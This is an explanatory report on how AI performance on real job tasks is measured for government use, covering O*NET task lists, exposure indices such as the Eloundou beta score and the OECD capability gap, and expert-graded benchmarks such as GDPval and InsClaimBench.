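# Measuring How Well AI Performs Real Job Tasks, for Use by Governments

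## What does a government need to know about AI and work?

Measuring how well AI does paid work is a young field that overlaps with labour statistics and the testing of computer systems. Researchers are trying to find out which parts of people's jobs AI can do, how well, and how fast that is changing. AI companies and universities have done most of this work so far, but official agencies are starting to use their measurements. By late August 2026, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which publishes much of the country's employment data, had sorted 831 occupations into four groups by how closely their work matches what AI can do.

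An occupation is a category of job defined by the work people do, regardless of who employs them, such as nurse, welder or insurance claims adjuster. A task is one piece of work within an occupation. American researchers mostly take their tasks from O\*NET, the Department of Labor's database of occupations. O\*NET OnLine lists 29 tasks for *Claims Adjusters, Examiners, and Investigators*, from examining claims forms to attending trials. Most measures of AI assess tasks, while most government decisions concern occupations, and much of the difficulty is in using results about tasks to draw conclusions about occupations.

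A capability benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a scoring rule, for testing AI models. Validity is how well a measure supports the conclusion drawn from it, so the same test can be valid for one conclusion and not for another. For example, if models write fifty good claim letters, that is decent evidence that they can write claim letters but weak evidence that insurers will employ fewer adjusters.

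### One letter, measured four ways

People often confuse four quantities when they discuss AI and jobs. Exposure is how much AI could, in principle, do a task or help with it. Performance is how well a given AI system does the task when tested. Use is how much of the task people hand to AI. Outcomes are what happens to jobs, hiring and pay.

An insurance adjuster, for example, sends policyholders letters explaining what the company will pay and why. Such writing is a large part of the job, and 93% of the workers who answered O\*NET's questions about the occupation said they write letters or memos every day.

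To measure exposure, a person or a model rates how much time AI could save on a task from its description, without testing AI on the letter itself. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 sort O\*NET tasks this way. Their instructions gave email drafting as an example of the top band, where AI cuts the time needed by more than 75%. A claim letter would presumably be rated at or near the top too.

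Performance looks less impressive. The same team, based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had 41 models attempt realistic examples of 6,648 tasks. People with experience in the occupation rated the responses without being told that AI had written them. The share good enough to use without edits was 55.6% in business and financial operations, which includes claims adjusters, and 63.9% in office and administrative support. These are averages over many tasks and models released between June 2023 and August 2025, so they probably understate how well the newest models handle a routine letter.

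A test of letter-writing alone would give a high mark to a clear, courteous letter that announces the wrong decision, so a government also needs to know how often AI decides correctly. *InsClaimBench* (2026), by researchers at Fudan and Nanjing universities, tested six models on 3,780 generated claim files covering car, property and health insurance. The models made the right decision on whether to pay in 74% to 80% of cases, and got both the decision and the amount right in 48% to 73%. Four human claims experts reached the reference decision about 97% of the time on a sample of the files. Three of the six models were "Flash" versions, the cheaper and faster tier of their makers' ranges, so stronger models may well narrow the gap.

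AI use can outpace all this. Fortune (2025) reported that the American insurer Allstate tried out a writing tool on 50 employees and then extended it to all 14,000 who investigate claims, in a business that sends customers 50,000 messages a day. AI now writes most of those messages and claims agents check them for accuracy, according to InvestmentNews' *Our insurance AI is nicer than our agents, Allstate says*. Reports differ on the number of staff involved. InvestmentNews says 23,000 representatives handle the messages, while Bloomberg Law's *Allstate CEO Says Bots Write Better Customer Emails Than Humans* (2025) puts the number of agents using AI at 15,000. These figures may cover different groups of staff, a problem that also arises, on a larger scale, when counting AI users across a whole economy.

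Allstate's chief executive, Tom Wilson, told a Chicago audience in January 2025 that he had not fired 100 people because of the tool but did need to hire fewer. Nationally, employment of claims adjusters, examiners and investigators was 356,100 in 2024, according to O\*NET OnLine, and 376,100 in 2025, according to BLS's *Claims Adjusters, Appraisers, Examiners, and Investigators*. These figures come from successive editions of the official projections and may not be strictly comparable, but taken at face value, the occupation grew by more than 5% while one of its large employers was handing its correspondence to AI. BLS nevertheless expects employment to fall 5% by 2035 as technology automates some of the work, though it notes that more floods and fires could increase demand.

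Near-universal use of AI at one insurer is therefore consistent with a rising national headcount. Writing the letter is one task among 29. Other insurers can hire enough to offset one that hires less, and a bad storm season creates claims whether or not AI writes the letters.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) warns in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* that a high exposure rating is not a forecast of employment, wages, productivity or adoption. Customer service representatives are among the 206 occupations in its highest exposure group, as TechInformed reported, and their employment fell by 4.8% in the year to May 2025, according to the Daily Herald. But researchers at the Chicago Fed found that the occupations to which AI is most applicable grew overall between 2019 and 2024.

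### Why adoption and outcomes show up late

Part of the delay arises because new technologies take time to spread. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, gives the examples of electricity, airplanes and computers, which took years or decades to spread through the economy because regulations, habits and procedures had to change first. In a presentation to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, BLS similarly observed that new technologies tend to displace jobs more slowly than technologists expect.

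The statistics add a further delay, which Goldschlag's *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* describes for the American sources. Data from the Census Bureau's large annual survey of businesses are two years old when released, and the detailed quarterly series on hiring and earnings runs about three quarters behind. One Census survey reports firms' use of AI every two weeks, but it has few regular questions on the subject.

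Figures that are published faster do not necessarily agree with each other. Goldschlag found that estimates of the share of American businesses using AI in 2025 ranged from 9% to 78%, depending on the definition of AI, the kind of use and the sample of firms. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) describes a trade-off between official data, which represent the whole economy but come slowly, and private data, which come quickly but from firms that may not be typical.

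Outcome data are also hard to interpret once they arrive. If employment falls in an occupation highly exposed to AI, AI is one of several possible causes. Goldschlag cites research in which working from home predicted the decline in hiring of young workers better than AI adoption did. A government that waits for employment figures may therefore have to wait again for economists to agree on what caused the change.

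### The case for testing models directly

Patwardhan and colleagues propose another way to gauge AI's potential effects on the economy, by directly measuring what models can do. They describe adoption, use and economic growth as lagging indicators. Researchers can test a model's ability to do a task before many firms have bought it. The result is also easier to attribute to the model, because outside factors such as storms and interest rates don't affect whether it writes an acceptable report.

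The trend that Mertens and colleagues found suggests what such a warning might look like. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the success rate of leading models on tasks that take a person about an hour and a half rose from roughly 60% to 70%. Success means work that is at least minimally sufficient without edits. If the trend continues, the rate for most text-based tasks will reach 88% to 97% by 2030, which the team regards as an upper bound because growth in computing power may slow. The team also found that improvement was spread broadly across short and long tasks, with no sudden jumps in narrow areas. Employment figures for claims adjusters would not have revealed any of this. The team concluded that governments have several years to prepare.

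How much warning a test gives depends on how reliably and how quickly ability turns into use, and that link is loose. Mertens and colleagues put all the necessary information into each prompt, whereas a real insurer has to connect the model to its files, satisfy its regulator and pay for both. The OpenAI team also gave models the full context of each task, and found that they performed worse with less. A high score seems best read as a sign that widespread use has become possible, but it doesn't show when that use will happen.

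Firms can also adopt AI before it scores well on tests. Allstate's claims staff were already working with AI in January 2025, months before either team began collecting the results described here. The letters the AI wrote did not have to be perfect, because agents checked them. For low-stakes tasks where a person checks the output, firms may accept performance that would be mediocre on a strict test, and a government watching only for high scores would miss this adoption.

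Test results can also become outdated. The newest model in the Mertens study came out in August 2025, and the current version of the results dates from July 2026. The exposure scores are older still, since the theoretical sources behind the BLS groups assume AI no better than that of mid-2023. A government could fix these problems by testing more often. Performance is the only one of the four quantities that anyone can observe directly for a new model in the week of its release, which is a strong reason to measure it while continuing to measure the other three.

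### The decisions that depend on these figures

The idea of a regular public series already has some official support. The National Academies committee imagined a frequent "task report", like the monthly jobs report, showing which tasks people do and which ones machines do. Staneva, in *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2*, describes an OECD project to build measures of AI capability that non-experts could read the way they read inflation or unemployment figures.

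The contents of such a series should depend on who will act on it. Decisions differ in how recent the data must be, how finely it must divide occupations, and how comparable it must be from year to year. Comparability is easy to lose. When the Census Bureau broadened its question about AI use in November 2025, the reported share of firms using AI rose from 10% to 17%. The table gives rough judgements of these needs for five decisions; none is an official requirement.

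| Decision | Timeliness | Occupational detail | Comparability over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training budgets | Yearly, with a trend that reaches several years ahead | Groups of occupations and the tasks they share | High |
| Career guidance | Yearly | Single occupations, ideally by local area | Moderate |
| Unemployment insurance | Weekly or monthly | The claimant's last occupation | High, with a baseline from before AI spread |
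| Employment projections | Yearly | About 800 occupations | Very high |
| AI regulation | Within weeks of a model's release | Specific tasks in which errors do harm | Mainly between one model and the next |

Employment projections show why AI test results need to be comparable. Every year BLS publishes projections for the decade ahead, and schools, jobseekers and state governments plan around them. BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* explains that the agency assumes technology will progress much as it has in the past, unless there is convincing evidence otherwise. Oregon makes the same assumption in its own projections, according to the Oregon Employment Department's *The Jobs Most Likely to Be Affected by Artificial Intelligence in Oregon*. If AI breaks the historical pattern, errors in the national projections will carry over into state plans. Test results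 measured consistently over time might help supply the convincing evidence, but a collection of unrelated benchmarks, each with its own tasks and scoring, probably would not.

Career guidance needs detail because each person is choosing a specific job. An online career navigator for New York State marks some of an insurance claims clerk's tasks as work AI could largely do on its own. It then suggests becoming a loan clerk, a job that pays about 1% more and that the navigator rates as about equally exposed to AI. Whether that is good advice depends on differences between two similar desk jobs that a broad category cannot show.

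Training budgets raise the same problem on a larger scale. Students in a course that a ministry funds today will graduate some years from now, so the trend in AI performance matters more than this year's score. Mertens and colleagues argue that, because AI is improving across most text-based work, people may gain little protection by moving to text-based tasks that AI currently does less well. If they are right, retraining adjusters for other office work could waste money.

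Tests of models help least with decisions about unemployment insurance. An agency that pays benefits has to know, within weeks, whether more people are losing their jobs and what work they did. California Policy Lab's *Technical Appendix Tracking AI Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data* (2026) links exposure scores to new claims for benefits in California. Other places may not have the records to do this. Goldschlag notes that the national series built from states' unemployment insurance records does not include occupations, though Washington state has begun to require employers to report them.

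Regulators need evidence about how a specific model performs a specific task. Suppose an insurance regulator must decide whether a company may let a model refuse claims without a person checking. Employment figures would not help. The regulator needs to know how often the version the company runs wrongly refuses valid claims, and on which kinds of policy. In *InsClaimBench*, all six models did worse on medical claims than on the other types. One of them, Kimi-K2.6, made the right payout decision on 87% of car claims but only 70% of medical ones. A regulator who saw only a single average for insurance work could approve the model for the claims it handles worst.

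## How are jobs divided into tasks and scored for exposure to AI?

To score a job for exposure to AI, researchers first need a list of the job's tasks. *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O\*NET System* (Putka, Voss and Lewis, 2026) reviewed 19 major studies of AI's effect on work and found that most relied heavily on O\*NET. Any error in O\*NET's lists therefore affects many scores, and comparing those scores with each other won't reveal it.

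### How O\*NET builds its lists

O\*NET gets its task ratings mainly from workers. A contractor samples workplaces from a commercial list of nearly 17 million, then samples employees within them, according to the Department of Labor's *O\*NET Data Collection Program* (2018). If an occupation is small or hard to find, the contractor instead recruits occupation experts, who need five years' experience as a worker, trainer or supervisor and some contact with the job in the past six months. An occupation is ready for publication once at least 15 people have completed each of three questionnaires. All three include the same task questions, so the task ratings for an occupation surveyed this way draw on about 45 people or more.

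Those people report, for each task on a list, whether it is part of their job, how important it is and how often they do it. They can also write in tasks missing from the list. *Identification of Emerging Tasks in the O\*NET System* (Klein, Pontikes and colleagues, 2025) describes how the programme turns these suggestions into new statements, which later respondents rate. O\*NET's *Task Statements* defines a task as "core" if at least 67% of respondents find it relevant and its average importance is 3 or more on a five-point scale, and as "supplemental" otherwise. The current release has 18,838 task statements, each tied to a single occupation.

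Updating the ratings takes years. The Department of Labor says it collects data on about 200 occupations a year, but O\*NET's *Appendix 4. Content Updates Since Release 4.0* shows that the five annual releases from 26.0 to 30.0 each updated task ratings for only 78 to 100 occupations. The August 2026 release updated 205, according to O\*NET's *What's New?* (2026), which also lists 912 occupations with data from workers or experts. Updating all 912 would take four and a half years at the latest pace and more than ten at the earlier pace.

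The programme is looking for faster methods. It has used AI, with experts checking the results, to identify drone-related tasks for 55 occupations. In June 2026 the Department of Labor asked the public for ideas on making O\*NET more timely and detailed (*Modernizing Federal Workforce Information Tools*, 2026).

### What the lists leave out

O\*NET is better at describing occupations than at tracking how they change. Meisenbacher, Nestorov and Norlander (2025), in *Extracting ONET Features from the NLx Corpus*, cite the National Academies' view that the survey updates slowly and that its design doesn't suit research on change over time. For example, O\*NET used to keep any task that at least 10% of respondents found relevant, but it raised the threshold to 25% from release 29.0. This affected 466 task statements in 228 occupations, in addition to the 80 occupations with new ratings. If a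 researcher scores a job by the share of its tasks that AI could speed up, deleting a few marginal tasks changes the score even though neither the job nor the AI has changed.

Exposure scores also don't account for how many hours workers spend on each task. A claims adjuster may spend half the week on one of the occupation's 29 tasks and an afternoon a year on another. O\*NET records how often people do a task and how important they think it is, but not how long it takes. Yin and Ogut (2026) note in *Who Uses AI?* that no data source representative of workers links their time to O\*NET's tasks. A score of 40% therefore doesn't necessarily mean that 40% of the working week is exposed.

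Some of what makes a person good at a job is not a task. HumRRO, the research organisation where Putka and Voss work, gives the examples of helping colleagues and adapting to change, and argues that studies focused on tasks may therefore give an incomplete picture. The review proposes 16 new AI indices for O\*NET, some of which would cover this kind of behaviour.

Few countries have detailed, regularly updated task data of their own, so most studies use the American lists. This is a problem for governments outside the United States because the same job can involve different tasks elsewhere. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for labour, warns in *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026) that people with the same job title can do quite different work in different countries, especially when one country is rich and the other poor.

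### Scoring each task by the time AI could save

The best-known scoring rule comes from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), a study by researchers at OpenAI, OpenResearch and the University of Pennsylvania. Under this rule, a task is exposed if a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could at least halve the time a person needs for it without lowering quality. Quality counts as equal if whoever receives the work would not notice or care that AI had helped.

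Raters give each task one of three labels. E1 means that the model alone, through something like ChatGPT, could halve the time. E2 means that the model alone could not, but that software built on top of it could. E0 means little or no saving, or worse work. The team then combines the labels into three scores for each occupation, where E1 and E2 stand for the shares of its tasks with those labels:

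- alpha = E1
- beta = E1 + 0.5 × E2
- zeta = E1 + E2

Take an occupation with 20 tasks, of which 4 are E1, 8 are E2 and 8 are E0.

| Label | Tasks | Counted in alpha | Counted in beta | Counted in zeta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| E2 | 8 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| E0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score (total ÷ 20) | | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

Beta, the score the team mostly uses, gives E2 tasks half credit and comes to 0.40. The score would be 0.20 if E2 tasks got no credit and 0.60 if they got full credit. The weight of one half is an unmeasured convention that reflects the extra investment the software would need.

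The example weights all tasks equally, whereas Eloundou and colleagues usually give core tasks twice the weight of supplemental ones. Beta would rise to 0.50 if the 12 exposed tasks were all core and the other 8 supplemental, and fall to 0.29 if the reverse were true. Whether a task counts as core depends on survey averages, which have margins of error. On the five-point scales that O\*NET puts to all respondents, the typical margin was about half a point in 2018. If the importance ratings for tasks are similarly uncertain, a task near the cut-off could be classed as core or supplemental by chance.

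A beta of 0.40 also doesn't mean that AI could do 40% of the job, because a person may still need half the original time to do an E1 task. The ILO brief's summary sounds much more like replacement, because it describes the rule as asking ChatGPT whether it could perform a task "at least as well as a human" in half the time.

Using the beta measure, Eloundou and colleagues estimated that about 80% of American workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% were in occupations with at least half exposed. Based on the human ratings, 3% of workers had more than half their tasks exposed to the model alone. This rose to as many as 49% when the team also fully counted exposure through other kinds of generative AI and through added software that did not yet exist.

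### Who decides what AI could do

The human ratings came from the study's authors and from contractors experienced in reviewing OpenAI models' answers. They knew the technology but mostly didn't know the jobs. To save effort, they largely rated "detailed work activities", which O\*NET shares between occupations, often without knowing which occupations were involved. For example, carrying out sales or other financial transactions is an activity shared by casino cashiers, who hand over money in person, and online merchants, who can do everything from a computer. The team collected extra labels where disagreement was greatest, and warned against treating either the human or the AI ratings as the truth.

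GPT-4 rated the same occupations' tasks using a slightly different version of the rule. GPT-4 and the human raters agreed 80.8% of the time on whether a task was E1. Because each gave that label to only about 15% of tasks, they would have agreed about 75% of the time by chance. The correlation between their ratings was just 0.22, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. These figures imply that, of the tasks people marked E1, GPT-4 also gave that label to only about a third.

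People's and GPT-4's labels agreed better on whether a task was exposed in any way, E1 or E2, with a correlation of 0.65. The labels were similar on where language models might eventually help, but not on what a model could already do alone. GPT-4's E1 labels also varied with the version of the rule it was given, with a correlation of 0.61 between the labels from two versions. Averaging over an occupation's tasks cancels some of this noise, and people's and GPT-4's labels agree much better on occupations as a whole. That may be enough for a training ministry comparing broad fields, but it isn't enough for a regulator interested in one task.

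### Going by way of human abilities

Other researchers identify which human abilities AI is gaining, then look up how much each occupation depends on those abilities. This avoids rating AI on thousands of separate tasks.

Felten, Raj and Seamans built an early, widely used index of this kind. According to the ILO, they started with assessments of AI's progress in areas such as image recognition and language modelling. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, judged how closely each area related to abilities in O\*NET, such as oral comprehension or arm-hand steadiness. The researchers then weighted the abilities by their importance in each occupation.

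Suppose an occupation uses only two abilities, oral comprehension with an importance of 4 and arm-hand steadiness with an importance of 2, and AI's overlap with them is 0.8 and 0.1. The weighted average is (4 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.1) ÷ 6, or about 0.57. An occupation with the two importance ratings swapped would score about 0.33. Nobody checks whether AI can do any particular piece of work in either occupation.

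Tolan, Pesole and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the occupational impact of AI*, used a similar method with more material and less reliance on American data. They linked 59 generic tasks, such as reading e-mails or lifting people, to 14 cognitive abilities, and linked those abilities to 328 AI benchmarks. The tasks came from O\*NET and two worker surveys, one of them European. Linking tasks to benchmarks through abilities lets a benchmark count even if nobody is paid to do what it tests. For example, few people play Go for a living, but the team argues that a machine that plays it well must have some capacity for memory and planning, which many jobs need.

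That argument is more reliable for people than for machines. Someone who plans well at Go may well plan competently elsewhere, while an AI system can be excellent at one game and useless at organising a delivery schedule. The index also measures how much research activity surrounds each ability, not how well AI performs. Tolan and colleagues chose this measure because scores on different benchmarks jump at different points and are hard to compare. They acknowledge that research effort doesn't always produce breakthroughs. They found that research was very intense in areas such as visual processing, which account for relatively little of the work people do in advanced economies.

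*Benchmarking the Future of Work* (Gulati, 2025) bases its index on AI performance, linking progress on benchmarks of language, reasoning and vision to 52 human abilities, and then to occupations through O\*NET. The scores can be updated directly from new benchmark results, which makes the index easier to keep current than a one-off round of ratings. Its accuracy still depends on how well the benchmarks measure those abilities and how well the abilities indicate whether AI can do the work.

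### The OECD's capability gap

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) first tried asking experts about job tasks directly. Kalamova's *Assessing AI capabilities on occupational tests* reports on two pilots from 2022. In the first, 12 computer scientists rated their confidence that AI or robots could do each of 13 tasks from German and American vocational tests, such as a manicure or a technical design task.

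At least seven of the 12 experts gave the same yes-or-no verdict on nine of the tasks, and the group split on the other four. Averaged over all 13 tasks, the most sceptical expert had 30% confidence and the most optimistic 73%. Tasks with short descriptions tended to get higher ratings, perhaps because they were easier or because the descriptions left out the difficult parts. Experts complained of missing context, and some searched the internet to find out what the work involved.

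For the second pilot, the OECD asked the experts to rate AI on underlying capabilities instead, using categories from the consultancy McKinsey. The experts found the categories unclear and the scales confusing. The OECD kept the idea of rating capabilities but built its own scales with the help of over 50 outside experts. *Introducing the OECD AI Capability Indicators*, released in June 2025, presented nine five-level scales, with full human equivalence as the top level. It placed the AI of the time between levels 2 and 3.

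In 2026 the OECD connected these scales to jobs. *The OECD AI Exposure Measure* compares what each occupation requires with what AI can do and reports the difference as an AI Capability Gap index. A small gap means high exposure. According to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*, three of the index's nine domains (vision, handling objects and robotic intelligence) concern the physical world. The other six are creativity, problem-solving, language, dealing with people, critical thinking (including awareness of one's own thinking), and a combined domain for learning, memory and knowledge. The index covers roughly 900 occupations, according to InvestmentNews' *OECD maps AI's biggest job risks* (2026).

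Office and administrative support has the smallest gap. Wealth Professional's *OECD maps AI's biggest job risks but could there be an upside?* reports that production work follows at 2.0, food preparation and serving at 2.5, and sales at 2.6. The largest gaps are in community and social service, at 6.4, and in legal occupations and education, both at 5.8. Like BLS, the OECD says its scores do not forecast job losses.

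### How far the scores agree

Indices built for recent AI rank jobs in broadly similar ways. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) compares several older exposure indices with a newer one, which was produced with nine different AI raters. The newer index's ranking had an average correlation of 0.80 with the index by Felten, Raj and Seamans and 0.76 with the human ratings from Eloundou and colleagues. Changing the AI rater moved these figures by less than 0.1. The correlation was only 0.31 with an index by Webb, who matched the wording of AI patents to O\*NET tasks.

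Even with a correlation of 0.76, two rankings will typically place the same job some 15 to 20 percentiles apart. That difference would be enough to move many occupations in or out of a retraining programme aimed at the most exposed quarter.

The choice of index can also change which workers seem to be affected. The ILO brief reports how several indices correlate with wages. Frey and Osborne's estimates of automation risk, which predate today's generative AI, have a correlation of −0.56, so low-paid jobs look most at risk. The correlation is +0.54 for the 2018 version of the index by Felten and colleagues and +0.42 for the index by Eloundou and colleagues, so well-paid jobs look most exposed. Frey and Osborne relied on experts who thought AI would remain unable to do most creative and non-routine mental work.

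The OECD's new index departs from the recent pattern on education and manufacturing. The ILO lists education among the fields that consistently score highest for exposure, but education has one of the largest gaps in the OECD index. Eloundou and colleagues found low exposure in manufacturing, while the OECD ranks production workers second only to office staff.

The share of a job's tasks exposed to AI and the OECD's comparison of AI with everything the job demands measure different things, so both can be right even when they seem to conflict. AI might halve the time a teacher spends writing lesson plans and reports, which raises the share of exposed tasks, and still be nowhere near able to run a classroom. On the OECD's measure, a job with modest demands in most domains can show a small gap even if no affordable machine does it yet. A ministry might treat the share of exposed tasks as a reason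 to change what teacher training covers, and the OECD's gap as a reason not to plan for fewer teachers, but it would be a mistake to use either measure for both purposes.

Scores also depend on which type of AI the researcher considers. *Who Delegates to AI?* (Lee, Cheon and Kim, 2026) points to an index based on reinforcement learning, in which AI learns by trial and error. That index gives high scores to gas plant operators and railroad conductors, whom indices based on language models overlook.

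### Judgements with a date on them

All these scores depend on the opinions of experts, crowd workers or AI models about what AI can do. Agreement between raters is some reassurance, but raters can share a mistake. AI raters may have learned from the same optimistic articles about AI, and human raters may all have outdated chatbots in mind.

The opinions also go out of date. People who applied the Eloundou rule had models of the GPT-3.5 generation in mind. In mid-2022, before ChatGPT came out, the OECD's experts rated communicating with patients and presenting new ideas among the hardest tasks for AI. An old E0 label is therefore weak evidence that a task is beyond today's models. The E2 labels have aged differently because they were partly predictions about software that companies have since had years to build.

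Ability-based indices are easier to update than task-based ones because the OECD can reassess AI on nine scales and recalculate every occupation's score without reviewing 18,838 tasks again. But every result depends on the same nine judgements, so if the experts rate AI one level too high on language, the error will affect every occupation that needs advanced language. Nine broad domains are also unlikely to distinguish between similar desk jobs, such as the insurance clerk and the loan clerk in New York's career navigator.

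If an agency repeated the task ratings every year, a higher score might mean that AI had improved, but it might also come from a new rater or a revised task list. In the 20-task example, dropping four E0 tasks as no longer relevant would raise beta from 0.40 to 0.50. Yin and Ogut note that ratings depend on which AI model does the rating, so switching to a newer model could also change the scores. The agency could separate these effects by having the old and new raters score the same list of tasks, and then scoring the revised list separately.

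Exposure scores remain the cheapest way to cover a whole economy, and the tasks raters disagree on may be the most useful part of them. Eloundou and colleagues found that people and GPT-4 tended to have trouble scoring meetings and negotiations, decisions and counselling where rules or norms call for a human, and tasks that older software already handles, such as making reservations. More opinions are unlikely to settle those cases, but for some of them an agency could give a model the task and have someone who knows the job judge the result.

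## How does expert grading of finished work produce a score?

OpenAI's GDPval benchmark tests AI on work from 44 occupations. Professionals wrote tasks based on work they had done, AI models attempted them, and other professionals compared each model's finished work with a person's. The score is the share of comparisons in which the model's work beats or ties with the person's.

### Choosing 44 occupations

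According to OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), the name comes from gross domestic product (GDP), which Patwardhan and colleagues used to choose industries. They took the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5% of US GDP in the second quarter of 2024, ranging from real estate at 13.8% to information at 5.4%. Together these sectors make up about three-quarters of the economy. The team then assigned each occupation to the sector that employs the most of its workers, and chose the five mostly digital occupations with the highest total pay in each sector. Retail had only four, so the total is 44 occupations.

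The occupations were chosen sector by sector, so they differ widely in total pay. Registered nurses earn $323 billion a year in total and concierges $1.8 billion, but concierges are included because they rank among the top five occupations in real estate. Insurance claims adjusters are not on the list because finance has bigger occupations, such as financial managers and customer service representatives. Each occupation has the same number of tasks, so concierges count as much as nurses in a simple average. A ministry that wanted a score for the whole economy would have to reweight the results by employment or pay.

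The team had the model GPT-4o label each of an occupation's O\*NET tasks as manual or physical work, or as digital or knowledge work. They weighted the tasks by their average ratings for relevance, importance and frequency, and accepted an occupation if digital tasks made up at least 60% of the weighted total.

Counter and rental clerks only just passed, at 64%. GPT-4o labelled 10 of their 16 tasks digital, including advising customers on the use and care of merchandise, but it labelled greeting customers and discussing what they want to rent as manual. If it had labelled the advice manual too, the clerks would have scored 57% and been excluded. With only two labels available, a lot of talking is labelled digital, which may help explain why registered nurses scored 81%.

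### From real work to a test task

The experts who wrote the tasks had at least four years' experience in their occupation, and 14 on average. OpenAI recruited them through LinkedIn and direct outreach and accepted about one applicant in ten. They had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz. Most lived in the United States, Britain or Canada, and all the tasks are in English, so the benchmark reflects how people do these jobs in a few rich countries.

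A task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and the deliverable that the expert produced in response. Patwardhan and colleagues reproduce one task in full. A concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii must write the standard procedure for booking stays through the hale club, a secondary membership that lets incoming members stay on the property before they buy a home there or while they build one. The concierge works from two Word documents, one listing the steps and the other containing screenshots, and must produce a branded PDF, suitable for print and screen, that the whole concierge team will follow.

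Someone has already collected the information on how the booking system works and which screens matter, so the remaining work is several hours of careful writing and layout. The experts estimate that half of the tasks in GDPval's public set take five hours or more, and that the longest takes 100 hours.

Every task went through at least three human reviews, and five on average. An AI model first flagged possible faults, such as a task that looked like only five minutes' work. A general reviewer checked that the task met the project's rules. A reviewer from the occupation then checked that it was typical of the job and that a colleague could complete it with the materials supplied. A final reviewer worked with the writer on any remaining problems. Experts rated the public tasks 4.5 out of 5 for how well they represent the occupation. Even if each public task is typical of the job, together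 they touch only about 14% of the O\*NET tasks in these occupations.

The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 per occupation. OpenAI published the requests and reference files for 220 of them, five per occupation, and reports its scores on these. Publishing them lets other researchers repeat the test but also makes it easier for the tasks to end up in models' training data.

### Grading without labels

Graders work in the occupation that the task comes from. They see the request, the reference files and the unlabelled deliverables, rank the deliverables, and explain their ranking in writing. Each model made three attempts at each task and three graders judged each attempt, which gives nine comparisons per task and nearly 2,000 per model. Each comparison took over an hour on average. At OpenAI's minimum pay of $40 an hour, grading one model would cost roughly $80,000 or more in graders' time alone.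 An agency could afford that a few times a year, but probably not for every new release.

The comparisons are not perfectly blind. Patwardhan and colleagues note that OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok. Graders who recognize AI work could mark it up or down according to their opinion of AI. The human deliverable has a separate advantage, because the person who produced it also wrote the request and knew exactly what was wanted.

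The way ties are counted makes a large difference to the score. Suppose graders compare two equally good professionals and prefer each of them 40% of the time, with ties in the other 20%. Each professional scores 40% if only wins count, and 60% if ties count as wins. Patwardhan and colleagues treat 50% as parity with experts, but if ties count as wins, a model can pass 50% while losing more often than it wins. For example, a model with 35% wins, 20% ties and 45% losses would score 55%.

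Counting each tie as half a win avoids the problem, because two equally good sides then score 50% each, however often they tie. Published figures usually aren't calculated this way. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, takes its GDPval results from the public leaderboard and shows the win rate by default, with wins plus ties as an alternative. Anyone comparing two GDPval scores has to check that ties count the same way in both.

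### From 47.6% to 84.9%

In OpenAI's first results, published in September 2025, the best of the seven models was Claude Opus 4.1, made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. Graders judged 47.6% of its deliverables to be as good as or better than the human ones. In the update presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, Patwardhan and colleagues reported roughly 74% for the top model, again counting ties. By June 2026, *AI Benchmark Update* (2026) listed 84.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a figure that came from OpenAI and presumably also counts ties.

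The best score therefore rose from just under half to well over four-fifths in about nine months. A model that loses 15% of its comparisons with human experts wins more often than it loses unless about 70% or more of the results are ties, which seems unlikely. Experienced professionals now appear to prefer the best models' work to their colleagues' work on well-specified office tasks of this kind.

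That also leaves little room to measure further progress. Patwardhan and colleagues suggest that testers could replace the human deliverables with work by increasingly strong models, so that the win rate never reaches a ceiling. The ranking of models would stay informative, but the score would no longer compare AI with people, which is the comparison most governments want.

In early results, win rates were highest on tasks that take a person less than two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer. The strongest models came close to parity in government, retail and wholesale, while every model did poorly in some other sectors. Claude Opus 4.1 stood out for appearance, such as slide layout, and GPT-5 for following instructions. Graders combine these qualities with accuracy into one overall preference, so the headline score doesn't show whether a model lost because of calculation errors or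 poor formatting.

In their written reasons, graders mentioned factual errors in only 2% to 3% of the samples from the four models analysed, less often than missing content. Perhaps the models rarely got facts wrong, or perhaps graders with an hour or two per comparison noticed a missing section more easily than a wrong figure in a spreadsheet.

A score also depends on how the testers set the model up. Letting GPT-5 reason for longer raised its result by up to 6.1 percentage points. The team then improved GPT-5's instructions and its scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, files and repeated attempts. They told GPT-5 to check its files before submitting them, and had another copy of the model pick the best of four attempts. The win rate rose by 5 points, and the stray black squares that had appeared in over half of its PDFs were gone. An agency that tracks scores from year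 to year would need to record these settings, or it could mistake the effect of a change in settings for an improvement in the model.

### How often graders agree

Two experts who graded the same deliverable agreed 71% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues count a pair of grades as 1 if they match, 0 if one expert preferred the model's work and the other the human's, and 0.5 if only one of them called a tie. Choosing between the two by coin toss would produce 50% agreement, so 71% is less than halfway from chance to complete agreement.

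Careful graders may still disagree. Two good lawyers can differ about which of two memos is better, and many of these deliverables were probably close in quality. But because of this disagreement, a single verdict is weak evidence, and the results are useful only as averages over many comparisons.

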